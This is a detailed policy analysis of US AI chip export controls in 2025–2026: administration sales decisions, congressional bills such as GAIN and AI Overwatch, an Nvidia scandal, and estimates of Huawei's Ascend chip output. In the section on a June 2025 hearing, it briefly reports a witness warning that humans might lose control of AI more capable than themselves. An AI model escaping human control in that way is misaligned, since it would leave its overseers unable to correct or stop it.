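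The same objection is weaker for the Qatari deal, because American companies would operate data centres with two-thirds of the chips. They could use the computing power themselves or rent it to customers of their choice, so those chips would add to American market share and to the computing power American companies control. The other 100,000 chips would go to a Qatari company, so their value to the US depends more on security rules and on whom that company serves.

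### Why adoption matters even if AI keeps improving

The case for spreading AI through the economy does not depend on AGI being far away, though people who favour exports often mention that it seems to be. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a major technology by using it across many industries. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the US benefited more from spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing, partly because it trained so many mechanical engineers. Michael Horowitz made a related argument about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of it.

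Neither argument assumes that a technology has stopped improving. If AI improves quickly, a country that is good at adopting it has more to gain each year. The administration took a similar position before GPT-5 came out. Trump's July order called for both American leadership in frontier AI and worldwide adoption, and the innovation section of *America's AI Action Plan* said that America must have the most powerful AI and lead in its use.

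The case for adoption would be weaker if one company's AI could make it far more powerful than everyone else within months, because the slower gains from using AI in factories and hospitals might then not matter much. But someone can expect steady progress, or even AGI by 2030, without expecting a takeoff that fast.

The evidence about adoption also supports chip exports less than the export camp suggests. Ding's theory is mainly about how countries use technology at home, so it is a better argument for training American workers than for selling chips to China. It could even be an argument against those sales. The H20 is especially useful for running trained models, which companies need to do when they use AI in their work. If wide use brings national power, selling H20s to China helps it gain that power. The theory better supports sales to allies, whose prosperity the US has reason to want.

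### What GPT-5 could have changed

When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the administration had already withdrawn the Diffusion Framework, made its first Gulf deals, promised Nvidia licences for the H20 and created the exports programme. The model's reception therefore cannot have caused any of these decisions. Mowshowitz argued the same that month, calling GPT-5 a new talking point for people who had already chosen their policy.

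GPT-5's influence on the 15% deal is harder to rule out because the deal became public within about a week of the model's launch. But the deal set the terms of sales that the government had promised in July to allow. GPT-5 could at most have made officials more relaxed about those terms, and the accounts of the deal mention money and legal doubts but don't suggest that anyone discussed the model.

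The H200 decision came four months after GPT-5's release, so the release could have influenced it. Officials who believed that AGI was distant would have seen less danger in selling China a much better chip than the H20, and two of Trump's AI advisers had said publicly that AGI was overhyped or not imminent. But the decision is poor evidence of that influence, because the administration had already approved the H20, wanted revenue and valued market share. It might well have approved the H200 even if GPT-5 had been spectacular.

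Other decisions fit the theory badly. Trump raised the possibility of selling a weakened Blackwell chip just after the disappointing launch, when the idea of a plateau was most popular, but decided against it in November 2025. If officials' view of timelines was driving policy, they should have become more cautious about exports during 2026, when people came to expect AGI much sooner. Instead, they licensed the first H200s that spring, and in November they tightened the rules on remote access for Chinese companies within days of approving the large sale to Qatar.

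Good evidence that GPT-5 mattered would show that it changed a particular official's position. For example, an official might have opposed selling the H200 in a memo written before August 2025 because AGI could be near, then dropped the objection in a memo that autumn, citing slower progress. Sworn testimony from someone who took part in the decision would also help. An official's speech mentioning the plateau would be much weaker evidence if it came after the decision, since people often add convenient arguments for choices they have already made.

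## Bills, hearings and votes on chips in Congress

While the Trump administration was deciding which chips American companies could sell abroad, members of Congress were writing bills to limit those sales. Their reasons are easier to trace than the administration's because sponsors announce their bills publicly and committees publish their votes. By 4 December 2026, none of the main chip bills had become law, but congressional leaders had agreed to add three of them to the annual defence bill.

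### The response to R1

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, responded to R1 by introducing the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), mentioned DeepSeek's low-cost model and the fall in technology shares. The bill would have amended the federal criminal code to ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, American research in China or with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI.

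R1 clearly prompted this bill, but the bill had no cosponsors and no matching bill in the House, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). Its import ban was so broad that it might have covered R1's freely available weights, which American developers were already downloading.

In February Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a House bill to keep DeepSeek's app off federal devices because they were worried about the data it sends to China. They would have had the same worry if R1 had been two years behind American models, so the bill is weak evidence of how Congress judged China's progress.

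The House Select Committee on China published the most detailed response, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), on 16 April. The committee found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company and that its answers followed Communist Party censorship. It thought DeepSeek had very probably copied American models by distillation, or training one model on another's output. It also cited reports that the company used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. The committee opened its summary with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US lead was about three months, rather than the 18 months some in the industry claimed.

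The committee's evidence about DeepSeek's chips was weaker than it sounded. In a press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek had more than 60,000 chips and might have evaded export controls to get them. SemiAnalysis's estimates add up to about the same total, but by its count only about one in six was an H100, which had never been legal to sell to China. Half were H20s, which the administration restricted only in the week the committee published its findings (Taipei Times, 2025).

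The committee recommended wider export controls, better enforcement and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. According to the Taipei Times, the committee's detailed proposals included more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), rewards for whistleblowers and controls on remote access to data centres. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in 2024, so on that issue R1 gave members a new argument for an existing policy.

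R1 was still being used this way more than a year later. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the committee that it was the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack on American models. He was arguing about the theft of AI models, which stricter limits on chip sales would not directly prevent.

### AGI at a hearing in June 2025

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic told the committee that he expected extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026 or soon after, and cited that timeline in asking for tighter chip controls. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, warned that humans might lose control of AI more capable than themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill on AGI safety.

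Clark and Beall's testimony shows that some members were taking AGI seriously six weeks before GPT-5 came out, but the two witnesses' arguments lead to somewhat different policies. Slowing Chinese companies down is an obvious response if the main danger is that China will build AGI first. If the main danger is that nobody can control AGI, chip controls help only if they give governments more time or make an agreement easier to reach, and American companies would need restraint as well.

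By January 2026, Matt Pottinger could argue for export controls before the House Foreign Affairs Committee without relying on a date for AGI. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that Pottinger quoted Chinese AI scientists who acknowledged that China was behind. Alibaba's top AI scientist, for example, had put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, and had named the shortage of computing power as the main obstacle. Such statements are better evidence than R1 of how much China needs chips, because they describe the shortage directly. But Chinese companies want American chips, so their scientists have some reason to emphasise the shortage.

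### Tracking, renting and making chips

The Chip Security Act, which Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. The bill would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips either to track where the chips are or to monitor their inventories, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a coded message from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply together travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out a data centre in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, since the delay could be due to distance or a congested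 network.

A location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips are where the seller said they would be. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law, which mainly covers the movement of goods and technology, to the use of controlled chips over the internet. The Senate let the 2024 version lapse, and the House passed another in January 2026.

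BIS then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its November 2026 rule covers rented computing by controlling the delivery of chips to data centres. A law would be harder to undo because a later administration would need Congress to repeal it.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. American controls on these machines work poorly if Chinese companies can buy similar ones from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the bill would give allied governments 150 days to match the American controls. In negotiations, members also softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China. Faisal reports that the revised bill would allow this work with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the bill would affect it more than Nvidia.

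### GAIN and the 2025 defence bill

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was the lead sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The rule would have amounted to an export ban whenever chips were so scarce that American customers wanted the whole supply. For example, if Nvidia could make a million chips, it could export 200,000 when American customers wanted 800,000, but none when they wanted 1.2 million.

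OpenAI's shortage of chips was therefore more relevant to GAIN than GPT-5's disappointing reception was. Nvidia said in September 2025 that GAIN addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to supply others. If that was true, GAIN would have blocked few of Nvidia's sales, though the paperwork could still have delayed others.

Banks and his allies attached GAIN to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often try to add unrelated measures to it. The Senate approved its version in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

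In December, negotiators from the House and Senate left GAIN out of the final text, after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The House passed that text the same week Trump announced the H200 sales. The Senate approved it on 17 December by 77 votes to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). The Senate had passed its earlier version, which included GAIN, by the same count. Neither vote shows how many senators supported GAIN, because both were on a whole year's defence policy.

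Banks later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. His office wrote in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the administration had put GAIN's core principles into its January rule on the H200. That fairly describes the rule's protection for American orders, but BIS can change that condition by itself, and the same rule made it easier to sell the H200 to China.

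### How the AI Overwatch Act works

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to Trump's announcement of the H200 decision. The committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. According to Khawam, the committee's version treats chips in two ways.

The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved a licence to sell chips of roughly the H200's level to China or another country of concern. The notice period would be 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the sale, but the president could veto it, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to block a sale the president was determined to allow.

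Mast's committee borrowed this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, and none has ultimately succeeded, which suggests that formal votes would rarely stop a chip sale. Congress has more influence over arms sales through an informal practice. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a sale weeks before the formal notice, and generally waits if a chairman or senior member of the minority party objects. The Overwatch bill would give Congress similar influence only if the Commerce Department adopted a similar practice.

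The notice requirement would still disclose decisions sooner. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of licences for the H200 and AMD's comparable chip. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to China's military. BIS responded that it had long been open with Congress about these licences. The public learned of the approvals six months after the last one, whereas the House bill would have given Congress notice before each.

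The House committee's bill requires the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. The ban also covers any H200-level chip first marketed after 1 January 2026. This is meant to stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H800 and the H20. If such a rule had been in force in 2022, DeepSeek could not have bought its H800s legally.

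The House bill would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. But it would have let approved American cloud companies put chips in most other countries with less paperwork. That would have helped the export camp spread American AI abroad, and the bill's supporters could accept it because the companies had to keep ownership and control of the chips.

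### From the House committee to the Senate defence bill

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks announced that he had secured a place for Overwatch in the Senate's version of the next defence bill, but the Senate had not yet added it. According to *Tech* (2026), a news article reposted by Banks's office, Overwatch was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators intended to add to the defence bill. The package also included the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. As of October, the full House had passed its own defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

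The Senate version of Overwatch is milder. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months instead of two years. For weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports would not reduce American supply or allow unauthorised people to use the chips remotely. Banks did not list the cancellation of existing licences among the main provisions. He presented the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. This was true of the ban on Blackwell sales, which Trump had decided against in November 2025.

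An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end around June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office. It would cover 2027, when some forecasters expect a decisive advance in AI, but would be less useful to someone who expects AGI in 2030, because it would expire first unless Congress renewed it. In defending the bill, Banks said the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority", but he did not say when he expected anyone to win.

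Some conservative groups also supported the restrictions. In August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action had asked House leaders to keep all three bills in the final defence bill. The groups argued that it was dangerous to sell rivals the chips and tools they need to challenge American dominance. The Foundation for American Innovation had used R1 to argue for controls in January 2025, but the groups' joint argument was about who designs and manufactures chips.

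### The case against the bills

David Sacks argued that the US gains influence when Chinese AI runs on American chips, which is a reason not to limit H200 sales at all. He also objected to Overwatch's effect on the president's powers. When someone on X described the bill as an attack on presidential authority, Sacks reposted the comment with the word "Correct".

This objection is legally weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. Khawam points to the defence bill for 1999, in which Congress responded to worries about China by putting commercial satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons. The objection is stronger in practice, because a president negotiating with Beijing may want to offer or withhold chips at short notice, and a fixed ban or a 30-day wait makes that harder. This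 is a drawback only if one thinks chips should be part of trade negotiations, which was much of what the bill's supporters disputed.

Shortly before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Several falsely said the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, approve chip sales to China. The bill would let Congress block a sale but not approve one. Mast blamed Nvidia for the campaign. Khawam notes that Huang publicly opposed the bill, but that nobody has established who paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

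Industry's objections differed by bill, and AI companies did not all agree. Nvidia and AMD stood to lose sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared the exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Each company's position matched its commercial interest, so these positions are not good evidence of how the bills would affect national security.

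Former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued in November for leaving the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Beijing also objected, calling the three bills a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### The Nvidia scandal of November 2026

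DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 added to pressure in Congress for tighter chip controls. In April, the House Select Committee on China published "DeepSeek Unmasked", which called for stronger export controls and better enforcement. In May, members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled chips. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the annual defense bill it passed in October. The measure would have required chipmakers to give US buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill in December.

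Members of both parties demanded investigations. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported that John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, said Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion". After Huang's return, several lawmakers said passing tighter controls had become more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*.

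The scandal is relevant to only some of these bills. It gave Congress good reason to ask whether Megaspeed's customers had used chips they should not have had, which bears on location checks and remote access. It also raised the question of whether officials had received honest advice. But whom Huang was seeing does not affect how dangerous an H200 is in Chinese hands, so the case for limiting its sale has not changed since October.

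Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the new remote-access rule had dealt with the problem and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. On 3 December, however, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the chip bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, described this as his first sign of support. His view mattered because his committee oversees export controls. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Tim Scott's was the last approval they needed.

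Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a hearing with Huang, who acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require some cloud companies abroad to install software that can track its chips. It was voluntarily starting to do part of what the Chip Security Act would require.

Congress is also examining the officials who approved the sales. Scott first asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on 10 December. Lutnick is now due to appear on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026). The committee voted to authorise a subpoena if he does not appear, Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*.

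By 4 December negotiators had not released the text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on a final version. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills, and Bessent's remarks in November suggested the same. To stop them, Trump would have to persuade negotiators to remove them, as happened with GAIN, or veto the entire defence bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. If Congress does not finish the defence bill before its term ends in early January, the three bills will lapse and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

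### What prompted each bill

| Bill | What its supporters mainly cited | Connection to an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's decoupling bill | R1 and the fall in technology shares | R1 prompted it |
| Ban on DeepSeek on government devices | Data going to China through DeepSeek's app | R1's popularity prompted it |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling, and later the Nvidia scandal | DeepSeek was one suspected buyer of smuggled chips |
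| Remote Access Security Act | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | The House first passed it before R1 |
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers' access to scarce chips | No direct connection |
| AI Overwatch Act | The approval of H200 sales, and military competition | No direct connection |
| MATCH Act | China's purchases of foreign chipmaking tools | No direct connection |

R1 quickly prompted bills, but they were either too sweeping to attract support or mainly about data. Its larger effect was to give members who already worried about smuggling, cloud access or copying a well-known Chinese company to point to. DeepSeek's success also made it harder to dismiss Chinese AI as years behind, which may have made other members more willing to listen to them. No one can tell from the public record how many votes that changed.

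GPT-5 seems to have had even less influence. The Senate passed a defence bill containing GAIN two months after the launch, and Mast's committee approved Overwatch three months after that by a margin of 40 votes. Support for controls should have weakened over this period if the talk of a plateau had persuaded many members that AI was becoming less important. This is only a rough test, because members can support controls for military reasons regardless of their views on chatbots.

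AGI came up in hearings, but the bills' sponsors made little use of it in their own arguments. Neither Hawley's announcement of his decoupling bill nor Banks's announcement of Overwatch mentioned it. Both wrote about competition with China, an argument that persuades colleagues who have never thought about AGI as well as those who expect it soon.

Trump's approval of H200 sales was the most important cause of Overwatch, the bill that would restrict chip sales most. A model release may worry members of Congress, but it leaves open what they should do. The approval gave them a specific policy to limit, the names of companies that would receive the chips, and a dispute over who controls export rules. The scandal then added pressure to pass bills that had been waiting since July, and probably did more to bring them close to passage than any model released in 2025.

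## Estimates of Huawei's chip output and whether controls created a rival

The bills in Congress would tighten controls that Jensen Huang considers counterproductive. In December 2026 he was still arguing that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market at home, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Supporters cite Huawei as proof that the controls work, because its chips are weaker than Nvidia's and it can't make enough of them. Both views could be right, because Huawei may be far behind today and still end up stronger in ten years than if Chinese companies had kept buying from Nvidia.

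### What limits an AI chip

An AI chip is a package that combines several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data. Packaging joins these parts with dense wiring, and software divides the work among many chips. American controls affect some of these much more than others:

| Part | Main Chinese suppliers | What the controls cover |
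|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | Advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and orders from TSMC in Taiwan |
| HBM | CXMT and, on a smaller scale, XMC | Advanced HBM and some of the tools for making it |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu and others | Some tools, but few of those that bond dies together |
| Software | Huawei, with its CANN tools | Nothing directly |

Without the best lithography machines, SMIC can't make its transistors as small as TSMC's. In a 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI put SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

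Large dies are a further problem because they are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work with the same density of defects. By the same formula, 18% would work at 665 square millimetres, roughly the die size in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. At 400 square millimetres, roughly the die size in the Ascend 950, its new chip for 2026, 35% would work. The smaller design would therefore give Huawei about 3.3 times as many working dies from the same area of silicon.

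This helps explain why the 950 has less total processing performance than the 910C, which McGuire took as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Huawei seems to have accepted a weaker chip because it could make more.

Memory was the tighter limit in 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, after the US announced its ban on advanced HBM but before full compliance was required. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in 2025. Including earlier purchases, China had obtained about 13 million stacks.

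### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million AI chips it expects from Nvidia. To compare their computing power, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares speeds on 16-bit numbers instead. Epoch AI's total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

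| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, and Huawei's output is 3.8% of that, a gap of about 26 to 1. The gap is this large because Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful.

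Unit counts also exaggerate Huawei's growth. The total rises by 86% from the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025. But 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, with the computing power of about 515,000 H100s, and the rest were older chips that added a little more. Huawei's output of computing power therefore grows by no more than 71%.

By the same conversion, each Nvidia H200 counts as one H100, so the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong in November could add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year. By May, the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, enough to match the full year's production.

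Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate is quite uncertain, but even the top of its range puts Huawei's output at only 6% of Nvidia's. It notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

The supply of Chinese HBM is the most doubtful part of the estimate. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was selling chips with its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM and found no replacement, its output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. The source of the memory therefore matters for enforcing the controls and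 for forecasts of later years, but hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia for 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 using Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, December 2025, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
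| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, which McGuire reports, was for all Chinese AI chips, and Patel and colleagues thought it was far too low. Much of the difference probably comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. If officials counted only what Chinese factories could make without foreign parts, both figures could be roughly right. But a chip with a Taiwanese die and Korean memory is just as useful to its buyer, so the higher figure is the better guide to China's supply.

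McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which he described as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. He said their firm, SemiAnalysis, had estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to what their September article predicted for 2026. His high case is therefore better treated as a central estimate. This strengthens his argument, because even then Huawei produces only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

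Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign memory. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is five times theirs, but the two estimates of chips with Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues knew Huawei could use slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used it in the 950PR, which it designed for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's text. That stage requires a lot of calculation but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's total would be 750,000 chips, slightly below 2025 and consistent with the decline Patel and colleagues predicted.

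Smuggled memory is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that had allegedly supplied China. It assumed that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it went to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

McGuire's best-known figures compare individual chips. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and he expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects a 17.5-fold gap per chip in 2027. Both took the specifications of future chips from the companies' own roadmaps, so their agreement is not evidence that the companies will keep to them. The gap in total computing power produced is larger, since Nvidia also makes more chips. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's total falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

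*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei split the Ascend 960, the successor to the 950, into two chips and moved the launch of the training version three quarters earlier. The company also acknowledged that it couldn't meet demand. An earlier launch does little to change that if Huawei still lacks the memory to build the chips in large numbers.

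### The gap from 2026 to 2030

Epoch AI separates Nvidia's advantage into the amount of HBM each company can get and the computing power it combines with each gigabyte. These figures count only Chinese HBM for Huawei:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

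For 2026, this estimate of the gap is about eight times as large as the full estimate because it leaves out Huawei's stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than it makes now with memory from all sources. Controls on memory therefore matter most in the next two years, and the lithography controls will matter more as Chinese memory production grows.

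Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its output today, but 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

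Huawei's main plan for making up for its weaker factories is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to stack dies in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to fit as many transistors into a given area as a process three or four generations ahead of SMIC's. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028, using a much more advanced process.

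### Where Huawei does better

Huawei is most competitive in linking chips together. Nvidia's fastest network connects 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 and its larger SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will connect 8,192. Each Ascend 950 chip in the SuperPoD performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300, so in theory a SuperPoD matches about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

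However, the chips in Nvidia's system can all exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in a SuperPoD share links that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks this may be tolerable for mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's, whose parts can be spread over many chips that send each other very short messages. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would settle the question. Linking chips also doesn't increase the number available. In his high case, McGuire calculated that Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, equal to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's current systems, whereas he expected Nvidia to build almost 300,000.

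Memory bandwidth per dollar is another relative strength. Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. The B300 reads its memory twice as fast, so both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. For a company that mainly runs trained models, this parity may matter more than Nvidia's 3.4-fold advantage in processing power per dollar. But Epoch AI had to assume the 950DT's price, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised it by 60%. If $20,000 was the old price, the chip now offers less than two-thirds of the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

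Huawei looks strongest in its share of the Chinese market. Huang said that Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that by June 2026 Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, were set to dominate sales of AI servers. Eric Xu, a Huawei executive, later said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

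Both governments were restricting Nvidia's sales, so these shares are poor evidence of which chips buyers prefer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These orders, worth more than $35 billion at list prices, suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, even weaker ones.

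### Training models on Ascend chips

Switching to new chips is easier for running a model than for training one. Training a leading model can require tens of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, so faulty software can delay or stop the whole run.

DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips in 2025 but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. Slow chips alone would have made the run longer or more expensive, so the failure to finish suggests that software or reliability was a bigger problem. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, McGuire reports, although its specifications suggest about 79%.

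DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. V4 can run on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it trained the model on. DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind the best American models. V4 attracted much less attention than R1, although a Chinese model that runs well on Chinese chips is more relevant to export controls than R1 was.

V4 is good evidence that Huawei can supply chips for running advanced models, but it is not evidence that China can train such models without Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run such models, half the number Epoch AI estimates for 2026. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia's chips for training.

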